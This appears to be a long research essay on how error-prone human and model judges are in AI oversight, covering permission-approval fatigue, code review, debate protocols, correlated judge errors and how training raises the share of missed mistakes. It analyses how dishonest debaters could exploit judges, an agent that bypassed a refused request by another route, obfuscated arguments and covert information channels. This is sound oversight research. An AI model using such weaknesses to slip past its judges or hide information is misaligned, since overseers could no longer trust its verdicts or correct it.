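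Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer, traditionally asked for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned that people stop paying close attention to such requests, a problem developers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are harmless, so the figure isn't an error rate. The same users don't agree to everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

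Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, to find out how many dangerous commands get through. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and let 116 through. People caught six of those 116, or 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. Because people did worse on the commands the classifier missed, multiplying the two miss rates would slightly underestimate the risk that a command gets past both.

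Anthropic sells the classifier that did better in these figures. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people in the bank experiment by Schechter and colleagues were less careful when their own accounts weren't at risk. The classifier also did better in data from real use, but this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

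People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of these seven, over four times the rate in Anthropic's test.

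Several differences could explain the gap. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were bad, supervision was the participants' whole job, and the actions concerned everyday matters such as spending money or deleting files. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many good ones while working on something else. Most real approval work is more like the Anthropic test, so 13.6% is the better starting point for a busy developer, and 60% for someone whose only task is to supervise.

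Another group in Yan's experiment could set standing rules in advance, such as never letting the agent delete anything. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. About 60% of the unwanted actions ran, nearly all after a person had approved them. Being able to refuse in advance did not help these participants, who mostly chose to decide later.

Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine but allows everything in the script to run. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they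 can't show how often approval fails.

Companies may also misread a long run of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route. A system that can do this, like Mira's agent, gets more than one attempt.

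### People who review AI-written code

Researchers have studied how people review AI-written code more than how many faults they find in it. Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a change written by a person.

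Their behaviour changes less than these answers suggest. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the code with this label for longer, by up to 60% for complex parts, but their eye movements showed no sign that they read it more thoroughly. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers deliberately didn't count how many each person found.

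An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, comes closest to measuring detection. Singh's team asked 385 developers whether to accept a small code revision, and varied both its complexity and the label showing who had written it. The label had no clear effect. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, and an agent can choose how complex to make its code. A guarantee that relies on code review needs a figure for the share of faults that reviewers catch, and neither the survey nor these two experiments provides one.

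### Model judges

Because human time is expensive, many training methods use a model to imitate the human judge. Model judges have their own biases, and the most common one in recent debate experiments is accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge whether a stronger model had solved programming and logic problems correctly. When the stronger model argued for its own solution, the judges became more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

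Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference and was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those two pairs also checked the solution themselves less often. One worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 31% with one, because it began to summarise what the two sides had said instead.

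Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals didn't change the verdicts. Rebuttals may still matter in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training with a deliberately weakened judge that heard an extra rebuttal led to almost the same final accuracy as training with a normal judge that heard none. The two results don't conflict, because Elasky and colleagues measured single verdicts rather than the results of training.

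Some model judges err in the opposite direction. One of the five judges in that experiment was too reluctant to accept correct answers, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often reject code that meets its requirements. Asking a model to explain itself or propose a fix can make it reject such code more often. An AI company therefore has to measure both kinds of error for the judge and prompt it intends to use.

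Judges' starting beliefs and the choice of model matter too. When Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with model judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma 3 4B. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in during discussion more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Copies of one judge share its mistakes, and discussion among them mostly spreads the majority view. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%.

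### The case against using the security record

Voters and email users were thinking about other things, whereas a company can choose its debate judges, pay them and give them one question at a time. Unlike the attackers in those cases, a dishonest debater also faces an honest one who points out the flaw. If these advantages are large enough, the failure rates from security research are far too high to apply to debate judges.

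People notice more when they can focus on one task. Those who only had to compare a ballot with a list found almost every change. Liu's participants had to spend a minimum time on each turn of the debate, and the researchers excluded only 31 of 400 for reading too fast or failing a question about the story. That suggests a rate of inattention below 10%, compared with the 50% or more that observers saw among voters. It also means that the accuracy figures from the debate experiments describe judges who were paying attention, and whose errors were therefore errors of judgement.

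Pay and selection seem to achieve less. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid, including the professional testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Professional status doesn't remove bias either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of court research, lists controlled experiments in which professional magistrates and jurors showed confirmation bias, anchoring on irrelevant numbers, and hindsight bias. But nobody in the 2026 debate experiments was an expert the researchers had trained for months and selected for accuracy, so those experiments don't show how good such a judge could become.

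The most important difference is that a debate has an opponent who can point out flaws, whereas the users who compared codes had nobody to tell them which digit to look at. Carro's judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, and a critic helped some of the models. But the dishonest side can raise objections too, so a judge hears a flaw claimed in every debate, even when the answer is correct, much as browser users see certificate warnings on harmless sites. Pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

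### The case for using it

Unlike most research on human judgement, security research studied people who faced attackers. AI debaters trained on human verdicts resemble those attackers, because training favours whatever mistakes people miss. In one experiment on codes, people missed 7% of average faults and 60% of faults chosen by an attacker. Such a gap should therefore appear when people judge AI, though its size will be different.

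The security figures are also too optimistic for debate judges because the tasks differ. The experiments with codes measured only how often people miss a visible difference. A debate judge can also read every word and still believe the wrong side, because she usually can't recognise the truth by sight.

Judges also tire. Testers' refusals of dangerous commands fell by more than two thirds over a long session, a decline similar to the habituation that researchers saw with security warnings. The debate experiments can't show whether this happens to debate judges, because participants in the main experiments judged only one debate each. A company training a model might ask each judge for thousands of verdicts.

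### Which assumptions the security record can inform

The security record doesn't apply equally well to all six assumptions about a judge. For the assumption that the judge looks at what they are judging, the record applies closely to people who approve an agent's actions while doing other work. It applies poorly to debate judges, at least at the start of a shift. Only measurements taken late in a long shift would show whether debate judges come to resemble approvers.

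Security research on whether people understand what they approve applies with little change to people who approve an AI's actions. Someone who approves a command that hides its effect has the same problem as Bybit's signers, who couldn't read the transaction data on their hardware devices. Judging a debate between AIs has no close equivalent in security, so estimates of those judges' error rate should come from trials with the actual subject matter.

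Security research offers almost no guidance on whether a judge is capable of the task. The people it studied could all compare digits or candidates' names, so their failures came mostly from inattention and poor design. In AI oversight, the task may be too hard for the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that current protocols assume one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly, while experts will continue to disagree on some subtasks in alignment research. For non-experts, the error rates of around 40% in the experiments by Carro and Shi are a more realistic starting point than anything from the study of ballots, unless the protocol reduces the dispute to something a person can look up.

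The security findings on manipulation apply to people who judge AI in direction but not in size. Phishing tests showed that the choice of message can matter many times more than the reader's training. The 8.6-point shift in Liu's debates shows that presentation also affects verdicts when an opponent can reply, but this result comes from only four styles and four stories. It is evidence that the effect exists, but a guarantee should not rely on it as an upper limit on the effect's size.

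Whether the display is accurate doesn't depend on the judge, so the lessons of Bybit apply in full. In the experiments on debates and approvals, every participant saw what the researchers intended. The error rates from those experiments would be irrelevant if an agent could alter the screen.

Finally, judges don't always report what they found. In at least four of the 72 cases where Recchia's participants corrected the model, they seem to have given the opposite of the answer they intended, and were right by accident. Such slips are mostly random. Approvals given under pressure to deliver are less random, because everyone on a team may feel the same pressure on the same day. Security research has better evidence on such approvals, including Herley's argument that people skip checks when the benefit goes to somebody else. That evidence applies to any judge whose employer counts verdicts per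 hour.

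## Calculating what the error rate does to the guarantee

An error rate that barely weakens one guarantee can ruin another. The effect depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes, who chooses the questions, and how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time. That is a lower error rate than non-experts had in the recent debate experiments, but much higher than people have when comparing two lists.

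### Majority votes and shared errors

If a company replaces this judge with a panel of five whose errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.12% + 0.64% + 0.03% ≈ 5.8%.

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick which three or four judges are wrong.

Now suppose that half of the 20% comes from questions that fool everyone. The panel always gets those wrong, and they make up 10% of all questions. On the other 90%, each judge must be wrong at some rate *r* that brings the total back to 20%, so 0.1 + 0.9*r* = 0.2, and *r* is about 11.1%. A majority of five with that error rate is wrong about 1.2% of the time. Overall, the panel is wrong on

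0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0115 ≈ 11.0%

of questions, nearly twice as many as before.

| Judges on the panel | Panel's error rate if all errors are independent | Panel's error rate if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

If a fraction *s* of questions fools every judge, the panel's error rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*M*, where *M* is the majority's error rate on the remaining questions. As long as each judge is right more than half the time on those remaining questions, adding judges shrinks *M* towards zero, but it does not change *s*. The formula for Bybit's signers had the same form, with a false display in place of a misleading question.

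A company can find out which kind of panel it has by having several judges answer the same set of questions with known answers. Five independent judges would all be wrong on about 0.03% of the questions, and five judges with shared errors would all be wrong on about 10%, so even a hundred questions should be enough to distinguish the two.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, proved a general version of this limit. As a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading, and no higher. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime, adding jurors won't correct the mistake. Condorcet's classical jury theorem implies that a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if its members vote independently and each is right more than half the time, but real jurors all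 see the same evidence. A later analysis, *Jury theorems*, concludes that the idea of infallible large groups is incorrect in almost all real applications.

A panel judging a debate also shares its evidence, and a dishonest debater writes half of it. The limit may be even lower, because Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal reader would. If most people misread a particular argument, a larger panel is more likely to misread it.

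Discussion during the debate may also fail to remove an error that judges share. In Carro and colleagues' panels of model judges, those given a false background belief lost between 1.7 and 12.6 percentage points of accuracy during the debate.

Random errors can also do more damage than the table shows if an attacker can try again. Suppose an agent can keep proposing a harmful command until it is approved once. With a single judge who misses it 20% of the time, the agent has a better than even chance of success within four attempts. With the independent panel of five, it needs twelve. If attempts are unlimited, even the panel will eventually approve the command. A guarantee for approvals has to state how many attempts the agent gets as well as how often the judges are wrong.

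### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Most panels fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. Statisticians summarise the overlap with an effective number of votes,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If *ρ* is 0, every judge counts in full, and if *ρ* is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. In the example where half of the errors are shared, *ρ* is about 0.44, so five judges are worth 1.8 votes. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/*ρ*, or 2.25.

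Model judges' errors overlap about this much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another in 1,000 sentence pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A company that assumed its judges were independent would underestimate the error rate of unanimous verdicts by a factor of more than 400.

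Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent, with ten annotators equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This estimate is probably too high, because the data defined the correct answer as whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. A mistake that most people make would have counted as correct, and those mistakes matter most for a guarantee.

More accurate judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were worth 1.4 independent votes. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was worth 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the original three, so adding judges for independence helps only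 if they are also accurate enough.

The effective number of votes is also too crude to use directly in a guarantee. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. If a few judges on a panel share a weakness that the others lack, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. An attacker who knows which judges share the weakness needs to win over only enough of the others to reach a majority.

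### Checking one step out of a million

Debate requires much less of the judge than a panel does, because the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. This technique is called cross-examination. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the debate or the original input, that a verifier must read to decide every debate about a given function correctly.

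They represent the computation as a circuit of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one according to a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts the record or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
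3. The verifier reads the number of that gate, the output Alice gave for it and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the output breaks the gate's rule, Bob wins. Bob also wins if he points to the final gate and Alice's own record gives its output as 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

The verifier reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a circuit with 2²⁰ (a little over a million) gates. Doubling the size of the computation raises this limit by one bit.

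The number of readings can't be reduced much further. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the verifier must be able to reach any of those bits, and it takes at least about 20 yes-or-no readings to lead to a million different places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that choosing the readings at random would save at most about three. For circuits with few layers, a different protocol can need fewer readings. The debaters trace a path from the final gate back to a single input, and the verifier reads one bit per layer plus that input.

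The technique can also reduce the work of judging. If the verifier would normally need a long calculation to decide who won, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can challenge one step of it.

The log₂(size) + 3 bound assumes that the verifier is a deterministic machine that reads each bit correctly and never misapplies a gate's rule. It also allows the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the verifier's workload changes when some steps require human judgement. Their bound counts the bits read, which is a poor measure of human effort when a step is a claim like "this study had an adequate control group" instead of "1 AND 0 gives 1". The judge's answer may still be a single bit, but getting it right could take a day's work and expert knowledge.

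### What one bad step costs

Suppose a written argument has 10,000 possible steps, and a judge would assess 99% of them correctly. A false statement would pass at the other 100. If Alice knows which they are, she can put her lie in one of them and work out everything else correctly from there, so her argument contains exactly one false step. An honest Bob finds that step and points to it, but the judge approves it, and Bob has no other false step to point to.

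Sometimes Alice can't use any of the 100, because the false step has to change the final answer. The table shows her chance of finding at least one she can use, assuming the steps that can change the answer are scattered independently of the judge's mistakes.

| Share of steps that can carry the lie | Expected number among the 100 | Chance that Alice has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99.4% |
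| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |

The structure of the argument therefore matters as much as the judge's accuracy. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, so one false judgement about any of those 50 could reverse the result. An argument whose conclusion holds even if several steps are wrong would give her far fewer such opportunities.

If the judge's errors were random, with a 1% chance of error every time it judged any step, knowing the steps wouldn't help Alice. She would win 1% of the time, and a majority vote of five independent judges would cut that to about one in 100,000. An average accuracy of 99% therefore doesn't show whether a judge's failure rate is close to 0% or close to 100%.

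A dishonest Bob has an easier task, because he can beat an honest Alice by pointing to any true step that the judge would wrongly reject, even one that doesn't affect the conclusion. If the judge reliably rejects 1% of true steps, a record of 10,000 steps gives Bob about 100 to choose from. Even if the judge rejects only one true step in 10,000, the record will contain at least one such step about 63% of the time. For Alice to have a 99% chance of presenting a record with none, the judge could wrongly reject only about one true step in a million. In this form of debate, completeness can therefore fail at a much lower rate of systematic error than soundness does.

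As a computation gets longer, the amount the judge has to read grows by only a few bits. But if the judge reliably misjudges 1% of steps of every kind, the number of steps the judge would get wrong grows in proportion to the whole record.

| Steps in the record | Bits the verifier reads | Steps the judge gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 23 | 10,000 |
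| 1,000,000,000 | 33 | 10,000,000 |

This overstates the problem for computations that repeat a few simple operations, since someone who understands an AND gate will get nearly all AND gates right. It is more realistic for research or law, where almost every step raises a different question.

### From average accuracy to accuracy in the debate

A guarantee could still use an average error rate if it limited how far debaters can shift the questions away from those in the test. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring them. Suppose people are wrong on a fraction *ε* of the normal questions, and the debaters make no question more than *K* times as common as it normally is. Then people are wrong on at most *Kε* of the questions in debates. If *ε* is 1%, the error rate is at most 5% when *K*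 is 5, but it can reach 100% when *K* is 100.

Developers can collect the questions that trained debaters raise and measure accuracy on those directly. They have to keep measuring, because further training changes the questions. They also need a source of correct answers. When a reader of the post asked how anyone could verify *ε* without one, a reply suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. This would reveal mistakes that extra effort can correct, but not those that the experts share.

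### Wrong verdicts during training

Debate is mainly a training method, so a wrong verdict also affects what the system learns. Earlier theorists mostly studied whether an honest debater can win, and assumed that training would find the winning strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model the learning itself in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round, the debaters receive a question, propose an answer and argue about it. They then see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The measure of success is how many wrong answers they propose in total.

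Lechner and colleagues proved that for any number *d*, there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but *k* wrong verdicts can force it to make on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each round, *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. If *d* is 10 and 2% of verdicts are wrong, the learner's error rate could be on the order of 20%, and more training might never bring it down to 2%.

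One way to picture the difference is that a wrong verdict can make the learner abandon a correct idea of how the judge decides. The learner may then have to relearn up to *d* lessons, without ever seeing a true answer that would expose the mistake.

Buhl and colleagues expected random errors to average out over training, and this result is a reason to check that expectation. In one of Lechner's examples, debaters with a faultless judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, no matter how many rounds they play. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts on average, in rounds drawn at random beforehand, the debaters make at least 1.5*k* mistakes. But these are constructed worst cases. The theorems also concern debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge, and so don't predict the error rate of a particular language model trained by ordinary debate.

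The developers may not notice that bad verdicts are spoiling the training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. In a separate test, Wu corrupted half of the preference labels and used the resulting reward model to pick the best of several answers. The chosen answers were no better than random ones, which is unsurprising because labels that are wrong half the time carry almost no information. But the reward model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

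### How training changes the error rate

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that training removes mainly the mistakes that reviewers catch. If so, an error rate measured before training can be out of date afterwards.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 900 are obvious and 100 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If each round of training eliminates mistakes in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, the totals change like this:

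| | Obvious | Subtle | Total | Missed by reviewers | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| After one round | 90 | 90 | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 9 | 81 | 90 | 74 | 82% |

After the training, the agent makes far fewer mistakes, and fewer of them get past review. But a company that still assumed an 18% miss rate after two rounds would underestimate the number of undetected mistakes, expecting about 16 instead of 74. This would happen even though the reviewers are no less careful and the agent hasn't tried to deceive them.

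The paper gives other reasons why reviewers may miss more of an AI agent's mistakes than of a colleague's. An agent can make errors that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. It may also rely on arguments that nobody can follow, or produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. A miss rate measured on human work would then be too low even before training begins.

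### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared errors can also mislead a judge who assesses every individual claim correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of ten hypothetical research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI agent isn't scheming. Together the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

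Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that a paper always gives a reassuring result for a safe agent and does so half the time for a scheming one. Ten independent reassuring papers then reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%, because a scheming agent would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times.

Now add a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case every paper would be reassuring whatever the agent was like. A scheming agent would then pass all ten with probability

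0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 10.1%,

and the chance that the agent is scheming, given ten reassuring papers, is 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9.2%. This is more than ninety times the first estimate. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 9.1%. Like the panel, the body of evidence has a floor that more of the same can't remove.

Some overlap is easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. But the agents that write the papers may also share weights and training data, and the reviewers may share biases. Checking papers in pairs isn't enough, because three or more can be related even when no two are. The relationships can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

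A company could ask an agent to select a few key papers, which would leave less evidence to combine, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Debate doesn't yet solve the problem of combining the evidence. It usually breaks a claim into parts that together prove it, which are simple to recombine, but research evidence comes as probabilities. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* concludes that existing oversight protocols can't satisfactorily recombine probabilities that depend on each other. Even if a judge decided every small question correctly, the final safety assessment could still be much too confident.

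### True arguments that affect later decisions

The calculations so far treat each decision as separate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption even when the debaters are truthful and the verdict is right. A debater can usually choose among several true arguments that would win, and the choice can convey information beyond the question under debate.

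In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and a debater can prove it with many different pieces of evidence. The debater selects the ones that suggest neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but is left with a slanted picture of what happened, and may later be asked who should pay for the repairs.

Holland and colleagues analyse a version of cross-examination in which Alice estimates, at each step, the probability that the next bit is 1, and Bob can challenge an estimate that is too far off. Alice also knows a hidden fact with two possible values, and shifts every estimate slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. If the shift is small enough, Bob has no grounds to challenge it, and the chance that the verdict favours Alice stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the computation warrants.

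But the shifts accumulate. If each has size Δ and the debate has *T* steps, the information in the record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it reaches a fixed share of all the information about that fact. When the computation is least sensitive to errors in single steps, the largest shift covered by the result is just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²*T* would reach 1 after roughly six million steps. This channel is therefore more relevant to very long records than to a short debate that a person reads in full, though a debater choosing among whole arguments may need far fewer steps.

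The proposed countermeasure lets Bob challenge a small bias that persists over a window of recent steps. A window of 100 steps can expose a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single step, but the verifier has more to check. The countermeasure limits only this way of conveying information, so a debater could still choose which true arguments to present.

These theorems measure the information in the record, but they don't show that this information changes people's later decisions. Holland and colleagues argue that it could, but they didn't test this on judges. If they are right, a fixed error rate per decision is the wrong input for a guarantee. Suppose a judge starts with a 1% error rate, and each debate on related subjects raises it by 0.01 percentage points. Over 1,000 debates, the fixed rate predicts 10 wrong verdicts, while the rising rate predicts about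 60. Panel members who read the same debates would acquire the same slant, so their errors would become more correlated as well as more frequent. Researchers could test this by comparing judges who have followed a long series of debates with new judges on the same questions.

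## Choosing a protocol that tolerates wrong answers from the judge

In the simplest form of debate, Alice can win with a false claim if the judge misjudges a single step. Theorists have proposed four less fragile designs, which accept a conclusion only if it would hold even if some answers were wrong. A wrong answer can come from an AI system or from the judge, and a proof that covers false statements by the AI may offer no protection against the judge's mistakes.

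### Letting the sceptic overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, addresses the judge's mistakes directly in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. He then lets Bob, the sceptical debater, overrule the judge on that many questions:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions, such as those about whether a study had an adequate control group.
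2. The software checks that the rule marks at most a fraction ε of questions.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds when a fraction ε of the judge's answers are wrong.

In the earlier example, a judge would wrongly approve 100 of 10,000 possible steps, and Alice won by putting her one false step among them. If ε is 1% of the 10,000 steps, an honest Bob can now mark those 100 and reject Alice's false step himself. But a dishonest Bob can mark 100 true steps instead, and if Alice's argument needs every step, he wins by overturning just one.

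An honest Alice may need a margin of more than ε, because both the judge's mistakes and Bob's replacements can count against her. Suppose she concludes that most of 300 studies support a treatment. If the judge is wrong about three studies and Bob can overrule three more, she needs 157 supporting studies, instead of 151, to be sure of winning.

The rule must also specify whether ε is a fraction of ordinary questions or of the questions that trained debaters raise, and this choice determines how the protocol is likely to fail.

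| ε is a fraction of… | Assumption about people | What Bob can overrule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | They are wrong on at most ε of the questions they normally receive | Possibly every question in a particular debate | An honest Alice may be unable to win, so completeness fails |
| Questions in debates | They are wrong on at most ε of the questions debaters raise | At most ε of the questions debaters raise | Debaters look for questions people get wrong. If they find too many, Alice can win with a false claim, so soundness fails |

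Developers also have to use the same set of questions for the assumption and for Bob's limit. If they test people on ordinary questions but limit Bob to a fraction of the debate questions, the judge may make far more mistakes in debates than Bob can correct.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, gave an example of the first weakness. In it, the judge is an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overrule every relevant one. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it.

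The same could happen with human judges. If ε is 1% of a million ordinary questions, Bob can overrule the answers to 10,000 of them. A debate about whether an AI agent sabotaged an experiment might depend on only 300 questions, so Bob could overrule the answers to all of them. These may also be the questions on which people most need correcting. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that alignment research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

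Dai also asked how anyone would choose ε. Besides trying to measure it, Irving suggests raising it until the protocol stops producing useful answers, then lowering it slightly. This would give developers the largest allowance for error that still yields useful answers, but it wouldn't show that the allowance covers people's mistakes.

Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so it would be too long to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The software asks Cliff whether he would reject a question, then resets him to the saved state so that he can't change his rule as the debate develops. It can check the limit by asking him about a random sample of questions, which takes no human time. But Cliff has to work out in advance which answers he would want to overrule. Irving doesn't know how to let him decide gradually, and isn't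 confident that the result will hold for debaters with limited computing power.

### Asking for probabilities when nobody can find the flaw

A debate can reach the wrong verdict even if the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but neither of the debaters, Alice and Bob, can find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor.

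Bob knows that one range must contain a factor, but he doesn't know which, so he has to guess. Alice divides the range he chooses into ten smaller ranges, and they continue until one candidate is left. The judge checks it, almost certainly finds that it isn't a factor, and correctly rules that Alice's last statement is true, so Alice wins the debate even though her original claim is false.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes encountered it in debate experiments with people and first described it in 2020. The 2023 protocol avoids it by making Alice write out the whole argument, which may be far too long for a complex task.

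Prover-estimator debate doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice can earn a small initial reward, which she is more likely to get if Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
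3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The software works out what these estimates imply about the claim Alice has just split. If they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains on average in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim to split next. In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

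In the example with the hidden factor, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true while remaining certain that the main claim is false. Alice picks a sub-claim, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is

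0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She does no better by saying that it is too high. Her lie earns her nothing, even though Bob never finds the factor.

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a true argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and Alice's conclusion needs every one of them. Bob says that one is false but he doesn't know which. Alice knows he is wrong, but his estimate for any single sub-claim is off by only 0.1. If the argument has six levels like this, his error at the bottom can be as small as one in a million, too small for training to detect.

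Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most δ, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρδ, where ρ is a fixed number. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In the example with ten ranges, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each sub-claim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

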